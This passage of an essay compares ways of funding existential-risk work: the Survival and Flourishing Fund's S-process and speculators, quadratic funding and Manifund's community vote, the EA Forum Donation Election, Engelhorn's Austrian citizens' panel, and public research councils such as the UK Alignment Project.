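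new budget = $200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

If Alice is also a recommender, the fund leaves out her own opinion.

The multiplier is the total Tallinn chooses for refilling everyone's budgets, divided by the total value of all their grants. With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if her grant is on average a third as good as the best dollar in the round. With a multiplier of 1, she would nearly always lose money, however well she chose. *SFF is doubling speculation (rapid) grant budgets* reported that Tallinn doubled the speculators' budgets after FTX collapsed, to help organisations that had lost funding. One commenter understood this as bringing forward money from the next round.

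The formula measures success by later support, much as Manifund does informally. Alice may spend her budget on something the recommenders will dislike, but if they consider the grant worthless, she loses the full $50,000 of future influence. Speculators who want to keep their budgets therefore have to predict what the recommenders will like, and those who often disagree with the recommenders will run out of money unless someone tops up their budgets.

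Speculators also largely decide which applications enter the main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Recommenders can add others but rarely do. This filter spares recommenders hundreds of hopeless applications, and a newcomer has to convince only one of about 40 speculators. But many speculators are anonymous, so an applicant whom none of them supports may not know who decided against the project.

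### The rounds so far

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* give the totals up to 2024:

| Round | Estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $1–2M | $2.0M |
| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5M | $1.8M |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3M | $3.6M |
| 2021, first half | $9–10M | $9.8M |
| 2021, second half | $8–12M | $9.6M |
| 2022, first half | $5–10M | $8.1M |
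| 2022, second half | $8M | $10.0M |
| 2023, first half | $10M | $21.0M |
| 2023, second half | $9–21M | $21.3M |
| 2024 | $5–15M | $19.9M |
| 2024, safeguards built into AI hardware | $1–4M | $4.1M |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.9M |

These add up to about $146 million, including $9.6 million in 2023 through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Every round since late 2022 has exceeded its estimate. The pot isn't fixed, so Tallinn can give more if the applications are strong.

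The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, and speculators had already given seven organisations a total of $0.59 million more than the round recommended for them. Biosecurity did fairly well by the field's standards. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million and SecureBio $754,000, together almost 7 percent of the total.

The fund expected to give $20–40 million in 2026. The main round again has 12 recommenders, with results planned for September. Three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, have their own recommenders, and their results were due by the end of November.

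### How much control does Tallinn give up?

The funder formally gives up no control. He was the only funder in 2024 and 2025 and is again in 2026. He and the fund draw up the list of possible recommenders together, and he or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators. He can also decline grants endorsed through the process and make others that weren't.

His trust in particular people can move a lot of money. In 2025 six recommenders worked on the main track, three on a track about using AI to protect freedom and three on one about fairness. Any of them could recommend money for any eligible applicant:

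| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12M | $15.0M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4M | $14.0M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |

The freedom and fairness tracks began with the same estimate, but the freedom track ended up directing nearly eight times as much money. In the second round of 2021, the most influential recommender directed only about twice as much as the least influential. Recommenders' own curves affect these totals, but Tallinn's curves and final adjustments are the obvious explanation for a nearly eightfold gap. The recommenders' power would be much easier to judge if the fund published the software's result before and after his adjustments.

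In practice the recommenders probably have a good deal of influence. In late 2021, none of them would have spent the whole pot alone, but together they found uses for almost all of it. Several recommenders' favourites therefore got money that a single adviser would have handed back. The bar was also lower than any one of them would have set, and nobody has checked whether the additional grants turned out well.

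However, at least five of the 2025 recommenders were also speculators. Two, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that was recommended $1.6 million. There is no sign that they steered this money, since 97 percent of it came from the freedom track and they served on the main one. There is also some turnover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three main-track recommenders, none of whom was among those named in 2025.

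The fund does more for grantees' independence through its matching pledges, which made up about 28 percent of the 2025 recommendations and pay out only when an organisation raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had to raise about $2.8 million from others to collect its full $696,000. This makes the centre less dependent on Tallinn, though not necessarily on the field's other large funders.

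Adding funders would shift more power than adding recommenders. The S-process can handle several funders, each with their own curves for the same recommenders. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) noted that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb took part alongside Tallinn that year. If ten wealthy AI company employees joined as funders, a recommender whom Tallinn stopped trusting could still direct the others' money.

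## What happens when a community or a citizens' panel allocates the money?

Jaan Tallinn helps choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders and can change their decisions. In participatory grantmaking, a community or panel makes the decision instead of the donor. Moskovitz dropped the idea because he couldn't say who would get a vote, but other donors have since tried it with much smaller sums, and an Austrian heiress tried it with most of her fortune.

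### How quadratic funding works

Quadratic funding lets many small donors steer a large donor's money. If people give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the rule sets the project's total at

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the large donor pays whatever the gifts don't cover. A hundred gifts of $1 produce a total of (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 is the match. A single gift of $100 produces (√100)² = $100, so it attracts no match at all.

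Vitalik Buterin and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed the rule in 2018 to solve a standard problem with public goods. Someone who pays for a public good bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so people give too little. Call the total F, and let bᵢ be what one more dollar of total funding is worth to donor i. An extra dollar from that donor raises F by √F/√cᵢ dollars. The donor keeps giving until this increase is worth exactly the dollar it costs:

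bᵢ × √F/√cᵢ = 1, so bᵢ = √cᵢ/√F

Since √F is the sum of all the √cᵢ, the bᵢ sum to 1. The last dollar of funding therefore brings the donors one dollar of benefit in total, which is the point where an ideal planner would stop.

The proof assumes that the match is unlimited, that people spend their own money without coordinating, and that they count only their own benefit. The last assumption fits existential risk badly. Most of the people who would gain from preventing an engineered pandemic will never donate to the project, and many are not born yet. If donors are selfish, the formula leaves out the benefit to those people and the project gets too little money. But if a hundred donors each count the benefit to the whole world, the formula includes that benefit a hundred times and the project gets too much.

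Real rounds also have a fixed pot, which organisers divide in proportion to the totals from the formula. This gives people a reason to back projects that others already like. Suppose three people have $1 each. One likes only project C, another likes only project B, and the third likes A and B equally. If the third person gives the whole dollar to B, the formula gives B a total of 4 and C a total of 1, so B gets 80 percent of the pot. If the third person splits the dollar evenly between A and B, those two projects together get only 77 percent.

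Cheating is a bigger weakness. One person with $100 and 100 false accounts can give $1 from each account and claim $10,000 instead of $100. Organisers can check identities, but that doesn't stop a project from paying real people to donate. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has run many quadratic rounds. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 in two of them and the matching funds came to $300,000, so each donated dollar attracted about $8 more on average. A project with an average match could have secretly paid its supporters back twice what they gave and still kept most of the money.

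One defence against bribery is to hide how each person gave, so that nobody can prove they earned a bribe. *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu's Second Set of QF Rounds* compares a round with private voting to an earlier round with public voting and reports mixed results. It's hard to tell whether secrecy stopped kickbacks, since people hide those anyway.

The best argument from experience is in Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), which compared the projects that donors favoured with those chosen by the Ethereum Foundation, the central funder for the cryptocurrency he co-founded. The foundation's grants went overwhelmingly to technology. Donors also ranked several education and community projects highly, including one in second place, and Buterin thought that they were right and the foundation had made "a genuine error". Advocates of participatory grantmaking hope for this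 kind of result, but the only evidence that the donors chose better is the opinion of Buterin, who helped invent the rule. The donors were also users of those projects, so they could judge them from experience.

### Manifund's community vote

In August 2024 an anonymous member of the effective-altruism movement gave Manifund $200,000 for a round called EA Community Choice. Half went to members, who could only donate it, and the other half funded a quadratic match. Manifund suspected that local knowledge gets lost when a few grantmakers make most of the decisions. According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, 340 people took part and 79 projects entered.

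Anyone in the community could claim $100 to donate, plus another $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as pledging a tenth of their income, organising a local group, working full-time for an effective-altruist organisation, or already having a Manifund account. Someone who qualified for everything had $800, eight times as much as a newcomer, and could have √8, or about 2.8, times as much weight in the match. The money was first come, first served, and one latecomer found that it had run out within hours.

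Manifund's payment record shows $99,230 in matching money for 54 projects:

| Project | Match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 | 25% |
| Act I, experiments with groups of AI systems and people | $14,830 | 15% |
| Connect For Animals, a platform for ending factory farming | $14,216 | 14% |
| New Roots Institute, which educates young people about factory farming | $10,071 | 10% |
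| The other 50 projects | $35,485 | 36% |

The median match was about $480. Judging by titles, projects on AI safety and other existential risks got about 44 percent of the match, but nearly all of this went to Lightcone and Act I, whose connection to existential risk is looser than a biosecurity laboratory's. Without those two, the share is about 4 percent. The only project clearly about biosecurity, an introductory course on pandemics, got $197. No project on the list is about nuclear war.

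This is weak evidence of how members would divide a real existential-risk budget. The round was for projects that help people learn about effective altruism, meet others in the movement or do more good. Manifund also suggested that participants reward projects according to how much they had personally benefited from them. People can judge a coworking space or a reading group that way, but they can't tell from their own experience whether a project helped prevent a catastrophe.

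The vote reached people whom large funders rarely deal with. Several entrants were volunteers in poorer countries who wanted a few hundred dollars, and one participant gave them money partly to show that others valued their work. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (Arepo, 2024) describes how a couple divided $600. They concluded that the round revealed a lot of untapped wisdom in the community. They preferred concrete plans and projects with a track record, and were less keen on AI and long-term proposals. They also disliked people donating to their own projects, which Manifund allowed if donors disclosed it, because such a gift gives others no information about the project's quality.

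Manifund relied largely on trust to prevent cheating. Austin Chen planned to accept what people reported about themselves and quickly check that they existed. He pointed out that nobody could pocket the money, the sums were small and every donation was public. Next time, he thought, Manifund could ask people to put in $10 of their own and forfeit it if they lied. These precautions seem reasonable for a $200,000 round but would not be enough for a $100 million budget, where a charity with 50 staff could gain far more by having them sign up all their friends.

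It wasn't clear what counted as cheating. One participant thought many people would see nothing wrong with agreeing to vote for each other's projects, although the formula makes such deals very profitable. Another assumed these trades were fine if each side cared somewhat about the other's project. Manifund was reluctant to allow negative votes because they might cause "drama". Without negative votes, people who think a project is dangerous can only give to something else.

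Large private gifts could also affect the match, since people could add their own money and quadratic funding reduces a rich donor's advantage without removing it. Chen mentions in Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $32,000 to one of the projects. If that gift arrived in time for the match, it counted about as much as 18 separate gifts of $100.

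Chen promised a write-up "someday" but doesn't seem to have published one, so the organisers' lessons come mostly from what he said before the results were in. Manifund's list of rounds has no second Community Choice, and his later history of the organisation, *What happened to impact markets*, describes years of regranting and other programmes but no further community vote. No quadratic round devoted to catastrophic risks seems to have followed either. Chen concluded from another Manifund experiment that complicated funding schemes aren't worth the trouble at a small scale, and the same may be true of Community Choice.

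### An election on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum has held a Donation Election every year since 2023. Its users pay into a shared fund and vote on which charities receive the money. EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* explains that charities qualify by posting about what they would do with extra money, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, matches the first $5,000. According to *Giving season 2025 announcement*, only people who had an account before the announcement could take part, a rule meant to keep people from signing up just to vote.

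Voters rank the charities. The organisers count first choices, eliminate the charity with the fewest, and pass each of its votes to that voter's next choice. They repeat this until three charities are left. *Donation election 2025 how to vote* warns that a public leaderboard makes tactical voting possible and that the organisers will look out for fraud.

A commenter under *2024 donation election results* objected that the election counted only each voter's highest remaining choice, which can eliminate a charity that a large majority prefers to the eventual winners. For example, a biosecurity group that everyone ranked second would be eliminated in the first round. When the commenter recounted the 2024 votes using everyone's full rankings, the same three charities won, but in a different order.

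In the latest election, 314 people voted and 44 donated, as Tremlett (2025), in *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, reports. The prize money came to $15,213:

| Winner in 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $6,694 | 44% |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | $4,260 | 28% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $4,260 | 28% |

Existential-risk groups got nothing. The 2024 winners were two animal-welfare organisations and Rethink Priorities, which researches several causes, so no specialist existential-risk group won that year either.

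Forum users may care about existential risk but have voted for other causes because they thought a few thousand dollars would make more difference in fields without a donor the size of Coefficient Giving. That would be sensible, but they didn't consistently pick charities that were short of money. Tremlett notes that the Shrimp Welfare Project expected its existing donors to cover its core plans, although it had ideas for spending another $5–10 million. The Against Malaria Foundation, by contrast, reported a funding gap of $462 million, and its prize covered less than a thousandth of one percent of it.

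The election's pot came to about $48 per voter. If each voter spent an hour reading the charities' posts, and an hour is worth $50, their time was worth more than the money they allocated. The election makes more sense as a way to get people to think about where to give, but it doesn't attract many donors. In 2024 the organisers added a second $5,000 match and put the odds of using all of it at 20 percent, according to EA Forum's *Donation election*.

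### Fifty Austrians and €25 million

Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress to a German chemical fortune, campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. In January 2024 she announced that she would give away €25 million, most of her inheritance, and let a citizens' panel decide who got it. She objected that Austria had not taxed her inheritance. The panel was called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung ("good council for redistribution").

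Engelhorn invited 10,000 residents of Austria to take part, Artdaily reported. The organisers selected a council of 50 members to be representative of the population, according to Fundraising-Magazin's *Macht was draus!* (2024). This method is harder to infiltrate than Manifund's, because nobody can get a seat by signing up. But it isn't completely random, since people who accept such an invitation probably have more free time and interest in the subject than those who ignore it.

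Experts advised the panel's members, who met over six weekends. Moses reported the result in June 2024 in *Group of Austrians picks 77 charities to receive heiress' fortune*. The 77 organisations were to receive the money over several years, an average of about €325,000 each. They work on environmental protection, education, integration, health, poverty and affordable housing, according to Courthouse News' *Austrian heiress' 25 million euro giveaway finalized*.

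None of these fields is existential risk, though some environmental work may bear on it. Engelhorn's panel was about redistributing wealth in Austria, so its members were unlikely to fund research on engineered viruses. The example shows that ordinary residents can agree within a few months on how to spend a large sum, but it doesn't show how they would spend a budget for preventing catastrophes.

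It also does not show whether they chose well. A study published by the Otto Brenner Stiftung, a German trade-union foundation, examines how the council and the press argued about inequality and redistribution, using the council's public communication and 162 articles and broadcasts about it. The study does not measure what the grants achieved. The published accounts of Community Choice and the Donation Election likewise report who got the money but not what it did. A donor could test whether panels choose better than a foundation's staff by running a side-by-side trial like the Volkswagen Foundation's.

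Time limits how many grants a panel can decide on. The Guter Rat chose an average of between six and seven organisations per day of meetings, assuming each weekend lasted two days. At that pace, a panel would need about 35 days to decide on the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving made for AI safety and related risks in 2025, and the proposals would be more technical. A panel could more easily divide a budget between fields, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and leave the individual grants to specialists.

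### A citizens' assembly for Open Philanthropy?

Readers of Cremer's 2021 post argued at length about what democratic funding of existential-risk work would mean. Her paper with Kemp uses Hélène Landemore's definition of democracy, in which many people with different ways of thinking have equal power, deliberate, and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. One critic asked whether this meant Open Philanthropy should set up an assembly representing the whole world and let it spend the money.

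The critic first argued that the principle would apply too widely. If risky decisions require democratic approval, every philanthropist ought to give their money to a government, including the donors who then gave $5–9 billion a year for work on climate change. Someone on the other side replied that elected governments aren't the only democratic institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments, works by consensus among experts from many countries. It doesn't award grants, and the critic pointed out that its members are hardly typical of humanity, but it shows that there are options between a decision by one billionaire and a global referendum.

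They also disagreed about what a panel would choose. The critic expected funding for work on AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to fall dramatically, arguing that the typical citizen of the world is religious, nationalist and unwilling to pay high carbon taxes. A supporter of the assembly answered that these attitudes have no obvious bearing on how someone would rank existential risks, especially if the size of the budget was already fixed. The critic gave no evidence beyond intuition. The supporter relied mostly on research about how diverse groups solve problems, such as the model Cremer and Kemp used, but this research provides little evidence about existential risk in particular.

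What a panel funds depends heavily on the question it is given. An assembly that can spend the money on anything might well choose schools and hospitals, while one told to reduce the chance of human extinction would have to choose between ways of doing so. The critic agreed that these were different proposals but thought that fixing the aim in advance was undemocratic. The supporter replied that every citizens' assembly starts from a set question, as those on climate and abortion did. That is true, but it also means that whoever writes the question keeps a lot of the power, and in this case that would be the donor.

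The supporter also suggested a trial in which Open Philanthropy's researchers would brief a citizens' panel on its existential-risk budget. If the case for this work is strong enough to justify such unusual priorities, it should persuade a random group of people who have time to hear it. If it doesn't, the researchers should ask whether the fault lies with the audience, their explanation or their reasoning. Judging the panel by how closely its choices matched Open Philanthropy's current spending would assume that this spending is right, which the critics doubt.

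The critic argued that Open Philanthropy's money shouldn't be used for this because it could do more good elsewhere. That is a fair reason not to hand over the budget, but a weak reason to reject a trial in which a panel makes non-binding recommendations. The trial would take only the members' time and the researchers' preparation. Even if it changed no grants, it would show which arguments people outside the movement find convincing.

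### Would a vote rule out hits?

The most serious objection came from someone who had been defending Cremer and Kemp in the same discussion. This person argued that using consensus and other democratic methods to award grants "would make hits based giving and policy entrepreneurship impossible" and would also be incompatible with finding neglected causes. A cause is usually neglected because most people haven't noticed it or don't think it important, and the same people would be voting.

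The objection applies strongly to majority rule. Suppose an odd but excellent project appeals to one informed person in five, and people judge it independently. On a panel of 50, about ten members would support it, and the chance of a majority is less than one in a million. If 12 recommenders use the S-process instead, and any one of them can secure funding, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one likes the project.

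Members of a real panel talk to each other, so ten enthusiasts might persuade the others or be talked out of their view. Engelhorn's council shows that a panel can agree on 77 grants, but not how many unusual ideas the council rejected.

Participatory grantmaking doesn't have to use majority rule, though. If Engelhorn had given each of the 50 members an equal share, each would have had €500,000, and ten enthusiasts could have put €5 million into a project the other 40 disliked. Dividing the budget this way would make a panel resemble regranting, except that the regrantors would be chosen at random. Quadratic funding also lets a minority fund what it likes. Act I, which came second in Manifund's round, is not the sort of safe project people expect committees to choose.

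Letting a minority of the panel choose projects also brings back the unilateralist's curse. Ten enthusiasts for a careless experiment with viruses could fund it over the objections of everyone else. Majority rule would stop them. It blocks projects that most of the panel opposes, which makes it bad for hits-based giving but useful as a safety check. A donor could let minorities choose projects and give the whole panel, or a separate group of experts, the power to block dangerous ones.

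Whether a panel would overlook neglected causes probably depends on how much time it has. People who vote on a website mostly rely on what they already know. A panel that meets for six weekends can learn that very little private money goes to preventing nuclear war, and may decide to spend more on it for that reason. Voters would plausibly ignore neglected causes in a quick vote, but no donor has tested whether long deliberation would change that for existential risk.

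### Whose vote?

The Forum and Austrian results reflect who took part at least as much as the voting method. A shrimp welfare charity won a share of the money in the Forum's election two years running, but it would probably do badly in a vote of the Austrian public. Few Forum users would have chosen to spend €25 million on social projects in Austria, one of the world's richest countries.

A vote among effective altruists costs little to organise, and the voters already know the organisations and have thought about how to compare causes. They are the right people to ask if a donor wants to find useful small projects within the movement. But most of them share the outlook that critics complain about, and many work for the organisations that would benefit. Manifund gave extra money to allocate to people who worked for such organisations or lived on grants from the movement, so possible recipients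 had more voting power than ordinary supporters.

Cremer and Kemp argued that everyone has a stake in decisions about human extinction. By that standard, replacing a few donors with 340 members of the same movement does almost nothing to make funding legitimate, and may even make it look more legitimate than it is. As Rosenstein warned Moskovitz, outsiders can also easily join a loose movement to get at its money.

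A panel of residents is much harder to capture, but residents of one country are only a small part of the people at risk. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also harm people outside Austria. A panel drawn from the whole world would be fairer, though it would need interpreters and a list of people to invite. It would still leave out future generations, who have the most to lose.

The experts who inform a panel may matter as much as its members. If Open Philanthropy's researchers wrote all the briefings, members would learn about existential risk mainly from the people whose judgement they were supposed to check. A panel that heard only from critics would also get a one-sided view. Letting both sides choose some of the speakers would help. A donor could test how much the briefings matter by giving two panels the same budget and different briefings. If the panels divided the money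 very differently, whoever chose the speakers would hold most of the power.

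## Could public research councils replace private donors?

Citizens' panels remain untested on existential risk, but governments have paid for parts of this work for years. Some of the money goes straight to state laboratories, and some goes through research councils, which spend tax money on projects they select with the help of outside experts.

### How much public money is there?

There is a great deal of public money for biosecurity. The latest progress report on the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) lists around £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and over £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. The funding for the centres alone is roughly 25 times the $99 million that Open Philanthropy had given to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by the end of 2021.

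Much of this money protects people, animals and crops against ordinary disease, and the strategy also covers antibiotic resistance, plant pests and livestock infections. Its report mentions mirror biology (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise) only as a longer-term danger. A fund to fill critical gaps in biological security has £15 million. Some of the spending does reduce existential risk, because vaccine factories and wastewater monitoring would also help in an extreme pandemic. The totals don't show how much.

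In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in computing credits, access to their models and technical help. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports another £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

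Research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, seems to be funded through occasional commissions rather than regular calls for proposals. For instance, the US Congress commissioned the National Academies to study the environmental effects of nuclear war, and they published the study in 2025.

Public programmes on AI safety are newer and smaller. The US National Science Foundation set out one of the first in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, runs *Safeguarded AI*. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the other three programmes in the table and also tests advanced AI systems.

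| Programme | Amount | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20M planned | archived |
| Safeguarded AI | £59M | £18M strand cancelled, cybersecurity call open |
| Systemic safety grants | up to £4M | closed to applicants |
| Challenge Fund | £5M | still on the institute's grants page in May |
| Alignment Project | £27M, some of it private | closed, repeat unlikely this year |

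The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at October 2026 exchange rates, which is close to what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025 and about an eleventh of what Coefficient Giving gave. Some of the other grants have little to do with existential risk. The systemic safety grants, for example, went to projects on AI in court decisions, the skills of machine operators and the privacy of wearable devices.

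Governments could afford much more. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has an AI strategy worth £1.6 billion over four years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That is about $535 million a year, nearly as much as the whole AI safety field received in 2025. But the strategy is meant to strengthen Britain's position in AI, so the obstacle is governments' priorities.

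Academic funders have also supported general existential-risk research. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute spent about £1 million a year and got most of it from academic grants. Its funders included the European Research Council, a public body, and the Leverhulme Trust, a private charity. The institute seems to have depended less on technology billionaires then than the critics' list of its donors suggests.

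### How a council chooses

The systemic safety grants followed a fairly typical procedure. Two parts of UKRI ran the competition, and the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* gives the numbers:

1. The funder published a call, and universities, businesses and non-profits sent in more than 300 applications.
2. More than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82.
3. An expert panel assessed those 82 for merit and potential impact.
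4. The AI Security Institute made the final choice of 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000.

In many council schemes, the panel's ranking and the budget determine which applications get funded, but here the institute made the final decision. An applicant could therefore impress the reviewers and the panel and still be rejected because the government had other priorities.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute selected projects for the Alignment Project in two stages. Staff first judged proposals from more than 800 teams on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. They invited 101 teams to write full applications and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 projects.

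Splitting the application into two stages saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose a first-stage application takes three days and a full one takes 22, the median Graves and colleagues found in Australia. The applicants would have spent about 4,600 days in total, compared with 17,600 if all 800 had written full applications. The three days is a guess, but the saving is large for any plausible figure, and the funder can achieve it without a lottery.

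Public funders can also be faster than their reputation suggests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund aims to answer a first enquiry within two to four weeks, spend about two more weeks working on the full application with the applicant, and decide within another four. The total of eight to ten weeks is similar to the Long-Term Future Fund's two months. These are only targets, though, and the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch in July 2025 to its first awards.

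Setting up a programme takes longer still. A forum post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, says the NSF's call came after a year of negotiation. The first deadline was three months after the call. Cooper (2024) reported in June that the NSF had announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million.

### Which work fits?

Research councils are best suited to funding university research, since they designed their rules for it. The NSF programme accepted proposals only from US universities and colleges and from US non-profits directly involved in education or research, such as museums, observatories and laboratories. Individuals could not apply on their own. The Challenge Fund is open to researchers in any country, but they must work at an academic institution or a non-profit.

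Payment rules can exclude formally eligible applicants. The Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a new organisation with no reserves may be unable to start even after winning the grant.

Newer programmes are more flexible. One Alignment Project grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, and ARIA takes proposals from companies, non-profits and mixed teams. Neither programme helps much with advocacy, because governments generally forbid grantees to spend public money on lobbying them. A council might fund a study of how a moratorium on advanced AI could work, but not a campaign for one. The organiser who received $2,500 from a Manifund regrantor would still need private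 money.

Some research does not fit councils' usual categories. A project on feeding people after a nuclear war might need a climate modeller, a crop scientist and an economist, and reviewers from each field may find the part they understand unremarkable. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, tested whether such projects do worse. For all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery programme over five years, they measured how evenly each was spread across fields and how far apart those fields were.

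Bromham and colleagues found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the lower its chance of funding, even after they allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. Researchers who need several disciplines should therefore expect worse odds in a general competition. This doesn't prove that panels were unfair, because proposals that combine distant fields may on average be less well worked out.

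A call for proposals on a single problem can avoid some of this, because its reviewers judge applications by their contribution to that problem. The Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. It also funded a Stanford team that wants to make AI training more predictable. The project received 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The FTX Future Fund's open call, by contrast, mostly attracted promising applicants whom the fund's circle already knew. A government's name and an academic format may well attract people who would never approach an effective-altruist funder.

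### Whose priorities?

A researcher with a council grant doesn't have to please Moskovitz or Tallinn, but governments have their own aims. The call for HRC's *2026 Explorer Grants*, the New Zealand health research scheme that chooses winners by lottery, requires research to directly address known health problems in New Zealand. Applicants must explain why the work should happen now, in that country and with government money. The government also wants a clear path from new ideas to successful businesses. Someone studying how humanity could survive a pandemic unlike any in history would struggle to meet these conditions, since the problem is hypothetical, most of the people who would benefit live elsewhere, and the work may not produce anything to sell.

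National governments have a more basic reason to spend too little on existential risk. Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's population, so if it pays to prevent a global catastrophe, over 99 percent of the people it protects live in other countries. A private donor who cares about everyone equally would count the benefits to all of them. Britain's own share of the benefit could still justify a lot of spending, but governments are tempted to let other countries pay.

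Britain is also directing its research money more firmly. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up ‘requires shift from inputs to outcomes’* (2026) reports that UKRI's budget will rise to £10 billion by the end of the decade, and that ministers expect more research serving government "missions" in return. UKRI had paused key funding streams during the change. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, complained that departments give UKRI a long list of objectives without ranking them. Existential-risk researchers could probably find an objective that fits their work, but they couldn't tell how much priority it had.

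Government priorities may not be much broader than the donors'. Cremer and Kemp complained that existential-risk researchers mostly ask how to make dangerous technologies safe and rarely study whether to stop them. The Alignment Project focuses on how to build and deploy AI that does what people intend. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers present this research as a way to increase public trust and get more people to use AI. A government with that goal is unlikely to fund research on bans.

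The state can also have a stake in the results of research it funds. The British government's biosecurity report warns that accidental releases become more likely as high-containment laboratories multiply, and the same government is putting £580 million into its defence laboratory at Porton Down, which handles dangerous pathogens. A scientist who suspects there are too many such laboratories would be applying for a grant from a government that owns one. Critics see the same conflict of interest when large donors decide whether to fund research on their own power.

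Public programmes can also end suddenly. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. In the United States, the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025 after the change of administration, many of them on diversity or misinformation.

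ARIA's change of course was more deliberate. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop AI with verifiable safety guarantees, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It later cancelled this part of the programme in what it called a "strategic pivot", and now seeks teams to build secure software with the help of AI. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* defends giving programme directors the freedom to stop work as well as expand it, on the grounds that AI is moving so fast. That is a reasonable way to fund risky research, but applicants depend on one director's judgement, much as they would at a private foundation.

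Even so, public money is not generally less stable than private money. When FTX collapsed, more than 100 regrantors lost their budgets at once, with no election or budget review beforehand to warn them.

Applicants to public programmes also have protections that few private funders offer. They can read the criteria before they apply, and the AI Security Institute has published how many applications passed each stage. Rejected applicants can ask the NSF to reconsider if they think the review was unfair. By contrast, an applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund may not know which anonymous speculators declined to support them.

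Accountability to voters is a weaker protection, at least for a subject this small. Times Higher Education reports that only 41 percent of people in a British poll felt research and development was connected to their lives. Few people are likely to change their vote over a cancelled round of alignment grants. Auditors and parliamentary committees probably put more pressure on research councils, and no comparable outside body can question how Tallinn adjusts his grants.

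### Private donors inside public programmes

The NSF programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it, a quarter of the planned $20 million. This was an efficient way for the donor to interest computer scientists in AI safety, provided the NSF would not have spent its share on the subject anyway. But the programme was only a partial alternative for researchers who did not want to rely on Open Philanthropy.

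The NSF put some distance between donors and applicants. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures couldn't take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Applicants couldn't volunteer extra money to make a bid more attractive, which stopped a donor from helping a favourite team that way. But these rules applied after the partners had agreed on the programme's goals, and a topic outside those goals had no chance, however independent the reviewers were. For example, the call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers.

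The Alignment Project has many more partners. OpenAI's £5.6 million makes up about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also contribute, so no single funder can easily dictate the agenda. But several funders build or sell the systems that the grantees study, and these companies all benefit if the public thinks the problem is solvable. I would worry more about a call for proposals that leaves out topics they don't welcome than about their staff blocking a proposal.

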